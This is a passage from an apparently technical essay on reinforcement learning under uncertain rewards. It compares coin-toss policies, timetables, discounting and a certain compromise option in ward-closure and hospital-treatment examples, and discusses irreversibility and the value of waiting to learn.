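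Plans for the whole run do much better. If the agent tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to close the ward immediately or never, its expected total is 250 under both rewards. It can also keep the ward open for 250 steps and then close it, which gives exactly 250 under both. This works like alternation, except that the agent can switch only once. If the agent has to use the same probability of closing the ward at every step, a probability of about 0.3% gives expected totals close to 250, though the ward then closes before the end about 80% of the time.

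The timetable is a good hedge only if the ward's value builds up step by step. If the ward matters because of an epidemic that may come at the end, closing it halfway through is as bad under $r_2$ as closing it at the start. The single coin toss still gives an even chance that the ward is open when it is needed.

Planning with state-action frequencies avoids the step-by-step agent's mistake because its equations account for every later step in which the ward would be closed. However, these equations discount later steps. With $\gamma=0.9$, a policy that closes the ward with a 1% chance per step gives closure a total discounted frequency of only 0.09, although the ward is almost certain to close within 500 steps. A designer who cares as much about a closure in step 300 as about one in step 3 therefore needs a discount factor very close to 1, or a separate limit on the undiscounted probability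 of closure.

Even without discounting, the planner's guarantee covers only the expected total. With one toss at the start, that expected total is 250, the average of 0 and 500. If the toss picks the wrong plan and the agent closes the ward, no later toss can make up for the loss.

### One draw and the sure middle option

Finally, suppose that A and B are both irreversible and the agent chooses only once, as with surgery that a patient can have or refuse but not reverse. Flipping the coin has an expected value of 0.5, and C is certain to be worth 0.4. The agent cannot alternate and has no later rounds to average out a bad result.

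*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) contrasts a patient, who cares about their own outcome, with a commuter, who can accept an occasional slow journey if the trip is fast on average. Suppose each patient can be treated by a coin toss, which gives an even chance of 1 or 0, or by a compromise, which gives a certain 0.4. A hospital that treats 100 patients by separate coin tosses is in the commuter's position and can expect a total of about 50, compared with 40 from the compromise, but each patient still faces the risk of getting 0.

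If the rewards are true utilities, an even chance of 1 and 0 is worth 0.5 to the patient even if they are treated only once, so being treated only once is not enough to make the compromise better for them. Any case for C has to rest on doubts about the numbers, a refusal to count the coin as a hedge, or what the agent might learn by waiting.

Reward numbers are often not true utilities. Designers usually choose rewards that are convenient to add up over time, and a total that is twice as large may not be twice as good. If the real value of a total $x$ is $\sqrt{x}$, the coin is still worth 0.5, but C is worth $\sqrt{0.4}\approx0.63$. A much milder curve also puts C ahead, since C wins for any power of $x$ below about 0.76. Over 100 rounds of repeated flips, the same correction hardly matters, because the coin's total is nearly always close to 50, and the square root of 50 is well above that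 of C's total, 40.

Misjudging the value of an outcome also does the most damage when the loss is irreversible. The coin's lead of 0.1 over C depends on the bad outcome being worth 0. If that outcome is really worth $-0.2$, the coin and C are equally good, and if it is worth less, C is better. A planner who is unsure about the value of a permanent loss can add candidates to the reward set under which the wrong choice is worth less than 0. The maxmin rule may then select C without a special rule about irreversible acts.

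C has a further advantage if it leaves A and B available. Suppose C is a temporary treatment that pays 0.04 per step, which adds up to 0.4 if it continues forever with $\gamma=0.9$. In each step, the hospital has a 10% chance of finding out which reward is true, after which it can choose the right treatment and earn 1. If $V$ is the value of continuing with C until that happens, then

$$V=0.04+0.9\,(0.1+0.9\,V),$$

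so $V\approx0.68$ under both rewards, compared with 0.5 for tossing the coin now. Waiting is better than the coin as long as the chance of learning is above about 2% per step. If the hospital will never find out, or if the patient's condition gets worse while it waits, C loses this advantage.
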